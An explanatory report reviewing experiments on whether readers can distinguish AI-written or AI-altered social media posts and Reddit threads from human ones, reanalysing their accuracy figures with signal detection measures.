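# Can Readers Tell AI-Written Social Media Posts from Human Ones?

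## What readers are asked to do, and how their success is scored

A large language model (LLM) is a system that learns from large amounts of text and writes new text on request. People use LLMs to write social media posts, replies and whole discussions, and some people run bot accounts, where software both produces and publishes the posts. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been testing whether readers can tell the difference by showing them a mix of human and AI material and asking which is which. In most of these experiments, readers do about as well as they would by guessing.

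"About as well as guessing" covers some very different results. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman found that readers classified short online self-descriptions correctly 50–52% of the time. *LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) reported 42%, which looks worse than chance, and *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) reported 61%, which looks better. These scores are not evidence that the 61% group was better at spotting AI. A single reader, with no change in ability, could score 42% on one task and 61% on the other because the tasks differed in what participants had to do and how the researchers counted their answers.

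### Posts, threads and accounts

The smallest thing a reader can judge is a single post. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), each participant saw five groups of six tweets, three human and three AI-generated per group, and labelled each tweet separately, with only a sentence or two of text to judge from.

Some studies show readers a thread (an opening post with the replies under it), which gives them more information than a single post. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, showed 1,095 people two threads each, with the first five replies, and asked them to click on every reply they believed came from a bot. Bouleimen and colleagues instead had people judge whole discussions. They put a real Reddit conversation next to one written by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B and asked which was human. Both conversations had the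 same usernames and profile pictures, and their comments were roughly the same length.

In *LLMs Among Us*, participants judged accounts rather than single posts. They spent four days at a time on a private server running Mastodon, an open-source social network, with 30 bot accounts built on GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2. Afterwards they marked the accounts they thought were bots. Unlike readers of single tweets, they had seen many posts from the same account and exchanged replies with some of the bots, so a clumsy reply on day three could expose a bot that had seemed human until then.

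Some posts also combine human and AI writing. An *AI-written* post is one whose wording comes from a model with little human input, while an *AI-altered* post is a person's draft that a model has reworded. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) uses altered posts, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma3:4b reworked under several prompts, from a basic request to refine the text to one that added an idea. The researchers count it as a mistake when a reader calls such a post human, but the reader is partly right, since a person had the idea and wrote the first version. A low detection rate for altered posts may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what "AI" means, and it should not be averaged with rates for AI-written posts.

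The human-written posts also vary between studies. Bouleimen and colleagues used real Reddit comments. In *LLMs Among Us*, human participants received personas worded the same way as the bots' prompts and posted in character. A student pretending to be a middle-aged baseball fan with views on world politics is perhaps not a typical human author, and this may explain some of the cases in which readers mistook human accounts for bots.

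### What accuracy leaves out

*Accuracy* is the share of all judgments that are correct. It mixes together two other numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of AI items that readers call AI, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of human items that readers call AI. How the two combine depends on the *base rate*, the share of the items that really are AI:

accuracy = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

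Accuracy can hide a reader's ability to tell AI posts from human ones. In an invented example, 80 of 100 posts are AI-written, and a reader flags 40% of the AI posts and 20% of the human ones. She correctly flags 32 AI posts and correctly leaves 16 human posts alone, so her accuracy is 48%, about what coin-flipping would give. Yet she flags AI posts twice as often as human ones, which she could hardly do consistently without picking up on some difference between them.

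Now keep the reader exactly as she is and change only the mix of posts.

| Posts shown | Accuracy of the example reader | Accuracy of someone who always answers "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 AI, 20 human | 48% | 20% |
| 50 AI, 50 human | 60% | 50% |
| 5 AI, 95 human | 78% | 95% |

Nothing about her ability changed between the rows. The last row also shows that a high accuracy can be quite useless: in that feed she flags 21 posts, and 19 of them are human. (A real reader's two rates would probably shift as the mix changed, so the table isolates the arithmetic and doesn't predict behaviour.)

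The right-hand column matters because real readers also tend to answer "human" when they are unsure, a habit that this report calls the *human default*. In the LinkedIn study, readers called human posts human three times as often as they called them AI (144 answers against 48), while their answers on AI-altered posts split almost evenly (275 "human", 276 "AI"). *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) also reports a lean towards "human", especially for social media posts. The habit does little harm to readers' scores in an experiment with mostly human posts. Where most of the material is AI, it can lower accuracy to well below 50%, so such a score does not necessarily mean that the reader is confusing the two kinds of text.

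### Separating ability from leaning

Psychologists' standard tool for this problem is signal detection theory, which they used in hearing tests, memory research and medical diagnosis long before language models existed. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the theory and gives the formulas. In this theory, every post seems AI-like to the reader to some degree. AI posts seem more AI-like on average, but some human posts seem more AI-like than some AI posts. The reader sets a cutoff and calls every post above it AI. A more suspicious reader sets a lower cutoff, which produces more hits and more false alarms but doesn't make the reader any better at telling the posts apart.

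*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average AI impression and the average human impression, in units of their spread. Researchers calculate it from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into the point on the standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the example reader, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. A d′ of zero would mean no ability. At 0.6 the two bell curves still overlap heavily, so the reader has a weak but real ability.

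The measure of leaning is c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. Zero means no leaning, and a positive value here means a lean towards "human". The example reader's c is about 0.55. Together, d′ and c contain the same information as the two rates, but they separate her ability to tell the posts apart from her tendency to favour one answer.

The LinkedIn study's results are close to those of the invented case. Readers caught 43.0% of the altered posts, and the published counts imply a false alarm rate of about 22%, with three judgments of altered posts for every judgment of a human one. Pooled over all readers, accuracy was 49% and d′ was about 0.6. Readers could also answer "don't know", and these figures count every such answer as a failure to give the right answer. Without those answers, the same data give a hit rate of 50%, a false alarm rate of 25% and a d′ of about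 0.7, and accuracy rises eight points to 57%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) also offered a "Not sure" option. Its formulas divide the number of "AI" answers for each kind of target, AI or human, by the total number of targets of that kind. If those totals include undecided answers, both rates are lower.

The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of AI posts and of human posts are equally spread out. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this assumption fails for airport security officers. The officers' d′ fell when the researchers told them to flag bags more readily, although a sound measure of ability should not have changed. One possible explanation is that some forbidden items are harder to see than others,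 which widens the range of impressions they give. AI posts plausibly vary in the same way, since some open with a chatbot's stock disclaimer and others could be anybody's. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a variant of d′ that allows for unequal spread. With the ratio they suggest for baggage, the invented reader's 0.6 falls to about 0.2. That ratio would need checking before being used for tweets, and as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, the right ratio can be worked out from graded ratings but not from plain yes-or-no answers. A d′ from very cautious readers is best treated as a rough figure.

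### Choosing between two

A *forced choice* removes much of the problem. The reader sees one AI item and one human item and must say which is which. Exactly one is human, so a general lean towards answering "human" doesn't affect the score, and a guess always has a 50% chance of being right. Bouleimen and colleagues chose this format to avoid acquiescence bias, the tendency to go along with whatever answer a question suggests.

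The conversion to sensitivity is different here:

d′ = √2 · z(share correct)

The √2 appears because the reader now compares two uncertain impressions. The difference between them averages d′, but it combines the errors in both, so it is √2 times as noisy as a single impression. All of these readers have d′ values below about 2 or 3, and in that range comparing two items is still easier than judging one at a time. *Retrieval tasks differentially influence memory for object features*, a memory experiment, also uses a forced-choice d′, to check whether strategic guessing had inflated the share of correct answers.

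The example reader, with a d′ of 0.6, should get about 66% right in a forced choice, although she scored 48% on the pile of mostly AI posts. The 61% that Bouleimen and colleagues report corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.4, so their readers, when pooled, are slightly less sensitive than she is.

Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) note in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* that yes-or-no tasks give more precise estimates than forced choice from the same number of trials, and that inexperienced participants often find them more comfortable. Most perception laboratories still prefer forced choice because they worry more about response bias. Forced choice is also less realistic for social media, where posts don't appear in matched pairs. It removes readers' bias toward one answer, which in practice is a large part of what determines whether a reader detects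 a bot.

### Empty boxes and forewarned readers

Both studies by Radivojevic and her co-authors used a "select all the bots" task. Participants ticked the accounts or replies they believed were bots, and anything left unticked counted as a "human" answer. But an empty box looks the same in the data whether the participant thought the reply sounded like a person, couldn't decide, skimmed it, or felt that three ticks were enough.

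When many of the listed accounts are bots, leaving boxes unticked lowers a participant's score considerably. The account survey sampled half of the 30 bots and half of the human accounts. If the 36 human places were spread evenly over the three rounds, the list had 15 bots and about six people. A participant who ticked nothing would then score about 29%, and one who correctly ticked only one bot would score 33%. Radivojevic and colleagues report that most participants selected only a few accounts, so low accuracy in such a task partly reflects how few boxes people tick. The thread survey drew on a pool of 2,566 bot replies and 459 human ones (85% bot), although the first five replies in each thread may have had a different mix.

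Participants in all of these experiments also knew that AI was present. The instructions in *When Detection Fails* asked them to spot the generated tweets, and Bouleimen and colleagues stated on the opening page that one conversation in each pair was artificial. Ordinary users get no such notice and have to become suspicious on their own while reading for some other purpose. Expectation alone can move the cutoff. Sterchi and colleagues explain that people who see mostly bags with forbidden items answer "present" more readily, which raises both their hits and their false alarms. A warning about bots could plausibly have the same effect on people reading posts.

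The researchers also tried to make sure that participants paid attention. Bouleimen and colleagues dropped 46 of 251 people for failing attention checks. Suspecting that people were not reading carefully, they also asked the rest to write a comment on each post. In *When Detection Fails*, the researchers discarded every answer from anyone who labeled either of two check tweets human-written. Nobody checks readers' attention on a real feed, so the published hit rates probably overstate how many AI posts the same people would notice while scrolling.

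They are not a strict upper limit, however, because a user on a real platform can open a profile, look through years of old posts or recognise a friend, and the experiments removed most of these clues. Bouleimen and colleagues replaced the usernames and pictures with fictional ones, and the accounts in *LLMs Among Us* had no photo, no biography and names like "User1".

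## Experiments with single posts

In these experiments, readers judge a single post from a sentence or two and usually a name the researchers made up. They can't ask the author anything or look up the account's other posts. Under these conditions, some groups of readers have shown no ability to tell AI-written posts from human ones, while others did better than the published accuracy suggests.

### Tweets from GPT-3

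*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) tested 697 people recruited through Facebook advertisements in October and November 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. The researchers chose eleven topics that attract disinformation, among them vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth, and collected 20 tweets on each. Ten came from Twitter users and ten from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and half of each group were false. Every participant saw one randomly chosen tweet per topic under an invented name and judged whether the information was accurate and whether a real person or an AI had written it.

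Participants correctly identified 63% of the human tweets and 37% of GPT-3's, so they called 63% of the tweets from each source human. For detecting AI tweets, the hit rate and the false alarm rate were both 37%, which gives a d′ of zero (calculated here from the published rates). Participants clearly leaned towards answering "human" and had no measurable ability to tell the two sources apart.

Participants called about two-thirds of the accurate tweets human (67% of the Twitter users' and 66% of GPT-3's), but only 60% of the false ones, whether a person or GPT-3 had written them. People are apparently a little more likely to suspect a machine when a tweet is wrong. This didn't help participants tell the sources apart, since people also write plenty of wrong tweets. The average score of 50% that Spitale and colleagues report for both true and false tweets is correct but doesn't show this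 difference.

Readers still reacted differently to the two sources. They recognized 84% of GPT-3's accurate tweets as accurate, against 72% of those by Twitter users. They also spent about 20 seconds on a GPT-3 tweet and 26 on a human one, although the tweets were about equally long. Spitale and colleagues think that GPT-3's tweets were easier to understand. If so, participants could have used this difference to identify GPT-3's tweets but didn't associate it with a machine, perhaps because few people in 2022 knew what machine-written prose was like.

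The participants noticed that they were struggling. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy), they rated recognising AI text at about 2.7 beforehand and 1.7 afterwards. They gave the second rating before learning their scores.

Two details matter when comparing this result with later ones. The researchers removed unfinished sentences from GPT-3's output, so a bot posting unfiltered text would have given readers more clues. They also assumed that people had written all the tweets they found on Twitter. That assumption was fairly safe in 2022, but researchers collecting "human" posts today can't rely on it.

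### Thirteen models in an invented election campaign

In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024). They asked each model to write texts for an imagined disinformation campaign in Britain: openings of news articles, profile texts for fake accounts, tweets about the news and replies to those tweets. One of the campaign's two stories accused a member of parliament of misusing campaign funds, and the models wrote about it once in a left-wing voice and once in a right-wing voice. The other falsely reported that the date of local elections had changed. A separate team of researchers wrote human versions from the same prompts.

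A total of 2,340 people took part between March and June 2024, and each saw AI text from only one of the models. For each type of text, they read 15 items written by that model and 15 written by people, and judged which were which. They could see the prompt while judging. Each person made 120 judgments.

Williams and colleagues measure what they call *humanness*, the share of a model's texts that participants took for human, which equals 100% minus the hit rate. Nine of the 13 models scored above 50%. Llama 3 scored highest at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%.

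The researchers treat 50% as the point at which people can no longer tell a model's text from human writing, but the share of a model's posts that readers call human isn't enough to establish that. If readers called 55% of a model's posts and 90% of real people's posts human, the model would pass the 50% mark, yet readers would still be fairly good at separating the two, with a d′ of about 1.2.

The comparison with the human texts in the same lists is stronger evidence. On average, participants called Llama 3's and Gemini's texts human more often than they called the human-written texts human. So for these two models, the false alarm rate was higher than the hit rate and d′ was below zero, which means readers picked up on some difference between the two kinds of text but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

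This reversal appeared only with the story about the member of parliament. It did not appear for Llama 3 or Gemini in the election-date experiment, whose participants all lived in London. Averaged over the models, those participants judged 44% of the AI texts to be human-written, compared with 53% and 48% in the other two experiments. The models may have handled local detail less convincingly, or Londoners may have known better what a local post sounds like, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

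The human texts may also have made the models' texts harder to tell apart from them. Like the students who played characters in *LLMs Among Us*, the human team wrote on assignment, and they produced many versions of the same message. Angry voters expressing their own views might have been easier to recognise as people.

Williams and colleagues also found that the more often participants took a model's texts for human, the more often they took the human texts for AI. The correlation across models was very strong (−0.92). The researchers didn't tell participants how many texts were AI-written, but suspect that they expected about half. If so, participants who took too many AI texts for human would have labeled more human texts as AI to reach half, which probably explains part of the correlation. The researchers also see a more worrying possibility, that convincing AI text makes people doubt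 genuine posts. They can't tell from this design how much each contributes.

The averages for Llama 2 and Gemma are also hard to interpret, because both models sometimes refused to write what the researchers asked for and the refusals went into the test in place of tweets. Participants spotted the refusals easily, and without them both models would have been among the hardest to detect. Anyone running a real bot network could delete refusals before posting, so Llama 2's low average is weak evidence of how well readers would detect its usable posts.

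Newer models generally passed as human more often, but size and general ability mattered less than one might expect. Phi-2, with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did about as well as GPT-4. Participants saw 15 texts from one model side by side, so they could notice repeated wording, which made the task a little easier than judging a post on its own. Across the three experiments combined, a text's odds of passing as human were 26% higher for each standard deviation decrease in the words it shared with its neighbours, though this effect was absent in the left-wing experiment.

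### Newer material, similar scores

Scores are also low beyond these two experiments. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of human attempts to recognise AI content, lists only two text studies with accuracy notably above 50%. One used narrative texts in Hungarian, and the other used conversational text with readers who had received advance notice. In the second study, people without the notice scored 52%. The review uses pooled accuracies because most studies don't publish scores for individual readers, so its results also depend on the mix of items.

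*When Detection Fails* found that tweets from a model with extra training on real tweets were harder to spot as AI-written than tweets from the same model without that training. Temple University (2025) describes a test by Chein, Martinez and Barone that used posts of about 50 words.

News articles seem to be at least as hard to tell apart as posts. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants on articles by people and by six models. Participants marked on a sliding scale how likely it was that a machine had written the article. Their ratings for human and AI articles did not differ reliably, even for models with only 7 billion parameters. With that many judgments, the study would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as a d′ of 0.6.

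Loth and colleagues also report that accuracy declined after about 30 judgments in a row, which they attribute to fatigue. Participants averaged only about two judgments each, so this estimate comes from a small and unusually persistent group. Still, fatigue could have pushed later scores towards chance in the election experiments, where everyone made 120 judgments.

In a small study, *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had language models from four families (GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama) imitate particular account owners, using 50 of each owner's real tweets as examples. The owners then rated how likely they would have been to write each of 20 imitations. They knew that the tweets were AI-generated, so the study did not test detection. But the researchers had mixed in two of each person's real tweets as an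 attention check, and 7 of the 19 participants did not rate their own tweets as "probably me" or "definitely me".

Davoudi and colleagues treated the seven as unreliable and excluded them. The seven may have been careless, or they may have been influenced by the instructions, which said that AI had generated all the tweets. A single old tweet may also have too few distinctive features for even its author to be sure of having written it, in which case a stranger has a poor chance of recognising that a person wrote it.

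### LinkedIn posts that a model has reworked

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, by Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, examines posts that began as a person's own text. The researchers searched about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, a public collection, for requests to alter an existing social media post. They found only 53 conversations with such a request, most often for LinkedIn, and based their four prompts on these requests.

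The researchers took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020, when no consumer chatbot could have helped write them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma3:4b, a small open model they ran on their own machine, rework each post with four different prompts, which gave 48 altered versions. The first prompt asked the model only to refine the post. The second asked it to refine the post to fit LinkedIn, the third added that the result should not sound like AI, and the fourth asked for LinkedIn style plus one new idea.

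The 214 participants, including 20 from a pilot, all used LinkedIn at least monthly. Each saw one original post and three altered versions of other posts. They first rated the posts for trustworthiness and transparency, with no mention of AI. Then they saw the same four posts again and rated how much they agreed that a human had written each one entirely, without language model tools. The midpoint of the five-point scale was "don't know / can't say".

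The breakdown of the 856 judgments below combines "probably" and "definitely" answers. The "don't know" counts and the totals by type of post are calculated from the published figures.

| Type of post | Called AI | Called human | "Don't know" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-altered | 276 | 275 | 91 | 642 |
| Human-written | 48 | 144 | 22 | 214 |

Readers recognised 67.3% of the human posts and 43.0% of the altered ones. Overall, 49.1% of the answers were correct and 13.2% were "don't know", a result Joos and colleagues describe as near chance.

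Acquiescence bias may have encouraged the answer "human", since agreeing with the statement meant that no AI was involved. It probably doesn't fully explain the result, because participants in the study by Spitale and colleagues also leaned towards "human" when they simply chose between "real person" and "AI".

### How 49% correct can include some ability

The answers in the table don't look like guesses. Not counting "don't know" answers, readers called half of the altered posts AI but only a quarter of the human ones, which gives the d′ of about 0.7 reported earlier. If every answer were independent, a rough 95% interval would run from 0.45 to 0.9. The real uncertainty is larger, because each reader gave several answers and all the posts come from six originals. Even so, it would be surprising if these readers had no ability to tell the two kinds of post apart.

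The mix of posts lowered overall accuracy, as it did for the hypothetical reader earlier. Three out of four posts were altered, and readers who gave an answer on these were right half the time. If readers had been as accurate on each kind of post but had seen equal numbers of altered and unaltered ones, overall accuracy would have been 63% (our calculation).

Fifty per cent is also a misleading baseline for this experiment, because three-quarters of the posts were AI-written. A participant who answered "AI" every time would have scored 75%. One who ignored the posts but said "AI" as often as these readers did, in 44% of the decided answers, would have scored about 47%. The readers got 57% of their decided answers right, about ten points more than that.

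A ten-point difference isn't much help in practice. When readers called a post AI, a model had altered it 85% of the time, but 74% of all posts with a decided answer had been altered. When readers called a post human, they were right only 34% of the time. They were sometimes confidently wrong, calling 10.6% of the altered posts "definitely human".

The finding that readers noticed something fits other work on AI writing help. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked about 10,000 people in Britain to rate political paragraphs without telling them which ones involved AI. Ratings of paragraphs written with and without AI differed on all 29 qualities the researchers measured. For example, AI-assisted writers seemed more confident and their paragraphs clearer.

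Ratings on the 100-point scales moved by 10.5 points on average when the model received only a number for the writer's opinion, and by 4.8 when it received a full paragraph to rewrite. Röttger and colleagues didn't ask these readers to identify AI, and the paragraphs were longer than most posts. But the results suggest that people can perceive differences between a reworked text and the original, and that these differences are smaller when the person supplied more of the text.

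### Differences between models and prompts

Joos and colleagues also give detection rates for each model and prompt. The percentages below count "don't know" as a miss. The d′ values exclude those answers and use the shared false alarm rate of 25% (arithmetic).

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma3:4b | Both models | d′, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | 44.8% | 32.1% | 38.7% | 0.6 |
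| Fit LinkedIn | 46.4% | 35.7% | 41.1% | 0.6 |
| Fit LinkedIn, don't sound like AI | 52.6% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 0.7 |
| Fit LinkedIn, add an idea | 52.8% | 44.1% | 48.6% | 0.8 |
| All prompts | 48.9% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 0.7 |

Readers recognised Claude's versions as AI more often than Gemma's under every prompt. The overall gap of about 12 points is roughly three times its standard error, again treating the answers as independent, so it probably isn't due to chance. Gemma is the smaller model, so this result fits the election experiments, where Phi-2 also did well. Joos and colleagues suggest that Claude's writing is easier to recognise as AI because it is more polished.

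Claude also changed the look of the posts far more than Gemma did. Its versions were on average 64% longer than the originals and had almost three times as many paragraphs, while Gemma's were 19% longer and had 9% more paragraphs. How closely a version kept to the original's meaning made no difference to detection. Nobody saw both versions of a post, so readers could not have compared them. This suggests that readers reacted more to form than to content, but with only six originals that remains a guess.

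The effect of asking a model not to sound like AI is less clear. The experiment gives no sign that the request made posts harder to detect, and only weak evidence that it made them easier to detect. Readers caught 3.5 points more of these posts than of those from a prompt that asked for a LinkedIn post but didn't mention sounding like AI. With only about 160 judgments on each side, that gap could easily be chance. Joos and colleagues say the request backfired, but they base this on a comparison with the simplest prompt (44.6% caught against 38.7%), which also differs in not mentioning LinkedIn.

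The detection rate was highest when the prompt asked the model for an additional idea. This prompt also more than doubled the average length of the posts. Because the model supplied some of the content as well as the wording, the answer "AI" was more fully correct than with the other prompts.

The choice of post affected accuracy more than any of these factors. Accuracy ranged from 37.5% for one of the six posts to 67.7% for another, a wider spread than the table shows between models or prompts. A different set of six posts could have produced a noticeably different average. The participants came from 33 countries and had an average age of 32, and only 37% were native English speakers. Joos and colleagues wanted a sample that resembled LinkedIn's users, so the results may not apply to readers of other platforms.

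### What a post on its own leaves out

All three main experiments hid who was writing. Spitale and colleagues gave each tweet a random name, Williams and colleagues replaced the politician's name and party with placeholders and showed no accounts behind the posts, and Joos and colleagues attributed every post to "Social Media User". This removes much of the information readers would have on LinkedIn, where people post under their own names to colleagues who may know how they write. A reader who has seen ten clumsy posts by a former colleague might well notice if the eleventh is smoothly written and ends with a rousing line.

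A longer record should also help readers spot bot accounts. There is a hint of this in the election experiments, where participants caught texts with repetitive wording more easily when they saw 15 of them together. Readers can see such repetition in an account's history but may miss it entirely in a single post.

The experiments also asked readers directly who had written each post. In the LinkedIn experiment, participants got this question on a second reading, after they had assessed the same four posts. Joos and colleagues therefore say their detection rate is plausibly an upper bound for a real feed, where nothing prompts the question. However, many participants may already have been suspicious during the first reading. In a questionnaire after the detection task, 64% agreed that they had judged trustworthiness and transparency by how much a post sounded like AI-generated text, but the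 task may have affected their memory.

Finally, nobody could reply to the posts. Williams and colleagues had each model write 15 alternative replies to a given tweet, but the models never received a response. In a real discussion, other users can ask a follow-up question or point out a mistake, and what the account writes next may be more revealing than its first post.

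## Experiments with whole comment threads

A comment thread gives readers evidence that a single post can't, such as whether five supposed strangers all use the same phrase, whether anyone disagrees, and whether a reply fits the comment above it. Still, when readers had to choose between a real Reddit thread and an AI-generated one, they were right only about 60% of the time in the two main experiments, which were three years and several generations of models apart.

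### GPT-3 and fifty new subreddits

In *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) built SimReddit, a tool that uses GPT-3 to fill a planned online community with invented members and conversations, so that the community's designer can see what might go wrong before real people join. To test how believable the conversations were, the researchers chose 50 subreddits (Reddit's topic communities) that had opened after GPT-3's release, so the model couldn't have memorised their threads. They gave SimReddit each community's goal and rules and had it generate new threads.

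Participants first browsed about 20 posts in the real subreddit. Then they saw a real thread, cut to at most five replies, next to an imitation, and tried to pick the real one. Each of four groups of 50 people saw a different kind of imitation. One group saw threads by crowdworkers hired to write posts and replies as though they were in the subreddit, and two others saw threads from reduced versions of SimReddit. The d′ values below come from the forced-choice formula given earlier.

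| Who wrote the imitation | Correct choices | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, full version | 59% | 0.3 |
| GPT-3, without personas for the members | 66% | 0.6 |
| Crowdworkers | 68% | 0.7 |
| GPT-3, without the community's goal and rules | 79% | 1.1 |

Bouleimen and colleagues later mistakenly criticised this experiment for comparing GPT-3 with crowdworkers instead of real Reddit users, when every pair included a real thread. The crowdworkers' result does support their wider point that threads written on request are a poor substitute for real ones, because readers spotted the crowdworkers' threads as imitations more often than GPT-3's. If the researchers had used the crowdworkers' threads as the human examples, GPT-3 might have looked more convincing than it was. The human texts in *LLMs Among Us* and the election experiments may have had the same weakness.

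### The Collective Turing Test

Bouleimen and colleagues also used real threads, but controlled the comparison more tightly. Their threads came from December 2023, after the training data of both GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B ended. ChatGPT was a year old by then, so a model may have written a few of the "human" comments, which would have made the task slightly harder.

The models wrote one comment at a time. For each comment in the real thread, the researchers gave a fresh copy of the model the opening post and everything generated so far, and asked it to reply to a particular comment in about as many words as the original commenter had used. The generated thread therefore had the same pattern of replies as the real one. The researchers told the model to behave like a Reddit user and not an assistant, avoid openly agreeing with others, leave off many full stops and include some typos. They gave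 it no personas or sample comments.

The experiment ran in May 2025 with 14 opening posts, on subjects from feta cheese to the afterlife. After exclusions, 203 people made 1,205 judgments, about six each. They were correct 61% of the time overall (the d′ of about 0.4 given earlier), with 66% against GPT-4o (d′ about 0.6) and 56% against Llama (d′ about 0.2). Each model's figure comes from roughly 600 judgments and has a standard error of about two points, so even the 56% is probably not pure guessing.

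The researchers had predicted that Llama would be harder to detect. Their preregistration, the plan they filed beforehand, mistakenly stated the reverse, but the reasoning next to it makes their intention clear. They suggest that Llama was trained on more forum-style conversation, and that OpenAI tuned GPT-4o to give the polished answers people want from a commercial chatbot. The experiment didn't test either explanation. Llama 3 was also the model that most often passed as human in the election experiments by Williams and colleagues, so its advantage here is unlikely to be a fluke of these 14 posts.

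### Whether longer threads are easier

Bouleimen and colleagues also predicted that longer threads would be easier to identify, because they give a model more chances to repeat itself or lose track of the conversation. They showed each participant the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments of a thread. In their main analysis, which assumes a steady trend, accuracy rose by only about four points between one comment and 16, and that increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

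This null result makes a large benefit from longer threads unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The range calculated from the published standard error runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 12. The real uncertainty is wider because the analysis accounts for differences between participants but not between the 14 posts.

A second analysis estimated each length separately. The percentages below are calculated from its published coefficients and apply to a typical participant.

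| Comments shown | Correct against GPT-4o | Correct against Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 49% |
| 2 | 67% | 57% |
| 4 | 65% | 54% |
| 6 | 69% | 58% |
| 8 | 75% | 66% |
| 16 | 66% | 55% |

Accuracy seems to peak at eight comments. The analysis assumes that length has the same effect for both models, so the two columns rise and fall together and don't confirm each other. Eight is the only length at which accuracy differs significantly from accuracy with one comment. This suggests that readers do better with eight comments than with one, but not that eight is better than six or 16. Each length had only about 200 judgments, so the standard error is three or four points. Bouleimen and colleagues call the pattern preliminary and say it needs more investigation.

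If the drop in accuracy after eight comments is real, missing information can't explain it, because the 16-comment version began with the same eight comments. Participants could have stopped reading there and done just as well. The researchers suggest that they may have got tired, or that a longer thread has enough natural-sounding variety to hide whether a person or an AI wrote it.

If every comment provided independent evidence and a reader used all of it, d′ would grow with the square root of the number of comments. Someone who was right 60% of the time with one comment would then reach 76% with eight and 84% with 16. Participants judging GPT-4o's threads came close to 76% with eight comments but fell far short of 84% with 16. Comments from one model share the same habits, so their evidence isn't independent and the calculation overstates how much readers could gain. Even so, participants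 seem to have learned little from the last eight comments.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had participants chat by text with a person and an AI system at the same time, then say which was the person. In a version with 15-minute chats, the number of messages had no detectable effect on accuracy either.

### What participants said gave the AI away

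At the end of the thread experiment, participants described in their own words what had made a thread seem AI-generated. Bouleimen and colleagues analysed the answers of the 58 people who had been right at least 80% of the time, because they expected the best performers to have the most reliable insights.

But six judgments are too few to identify the best performers. Reaching 80% meant getting at least five out of six right. If all 203 participants had had the same 61% chance of being right each time, about a quarter of them, or roughly 50 people, would have reached that score by luck. The actual number, 58, is within the range expected by chance. Some of the 58 may well have been unusually good at this, but the scores aren't enough to tell which ones, or whether any were.

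Their answers are therefore better evidence of what ordinary participants think they notice than of which cues work. Comparing them with the answers of people who scored badly would help, because if both groups named the same cues, those cues couldn't explain the difference in their scores.

Style came up in 82.5% of the answers, content in 49.1% and visible format in 17.5%. It is less clear which aspect of style was most common, because the paper's table and running text differ. In the table, 49.1% mentioned formality, meaning text that seemed too polished, professional or robotic, and 21.1% mentioned a lack of typos and slang. In the running text, the 49.1% figure is for tone, meaning a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour. The table is probably right, because the paper's discussion also emphasises formality and missing slang. The categories are also blurry. When the two researchers first sorted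 the answers separately, their agreement on formality was weak (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The most common complaint about content, in 19.3% of answers, was that the commenters agreed too much or lacked personality. Participants also complained of too much explanation (15.8%) and a lack of genuine personal opinions (12.3%). The complaints about agreement and missing typos are surprising, since the researchers had told the models not to agree openly and to make some typos. Perhaps the models followed these instructions poorly. Participants may also have been describing how they expect a chatbot to write.

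Comment length is the most doubtful cue. It appeared in 14% of answers, and several participants said the AI comments were longer, although the researchers had roughly matched the word counts. Bouleimen and colleagues think the models may put less information into the same number of words, which makes their comments feel longer. Or participants may have chosen on a vague impression and come up with a familiar reason afterwards.

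The two kinds of text do differ, since the classifiers in *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* were always at least 87% accurate and did especially well on Reddit replies. Readers may notice some of those differences without being able to describe them.

### Why 30% is a poor pass mark

Bouleimen and colleagues point out that their participants chose the wrong thread 39% of the time, which exceeds the 30% "traditionally associated with passing the Turing Test". The mathematician Alan Turing proposed that test in a 1950 paper. In it, a questioner exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. The 30% figure is usually traced to a forecast in the paper that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Turing was predicting progress,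 and his figure is a weak standard for claiming that people can't tell the difference. A reader who is right 70% of the time has a d′ of about 0.7, which is higher than the participants' d′ against either model in the thread experiment.

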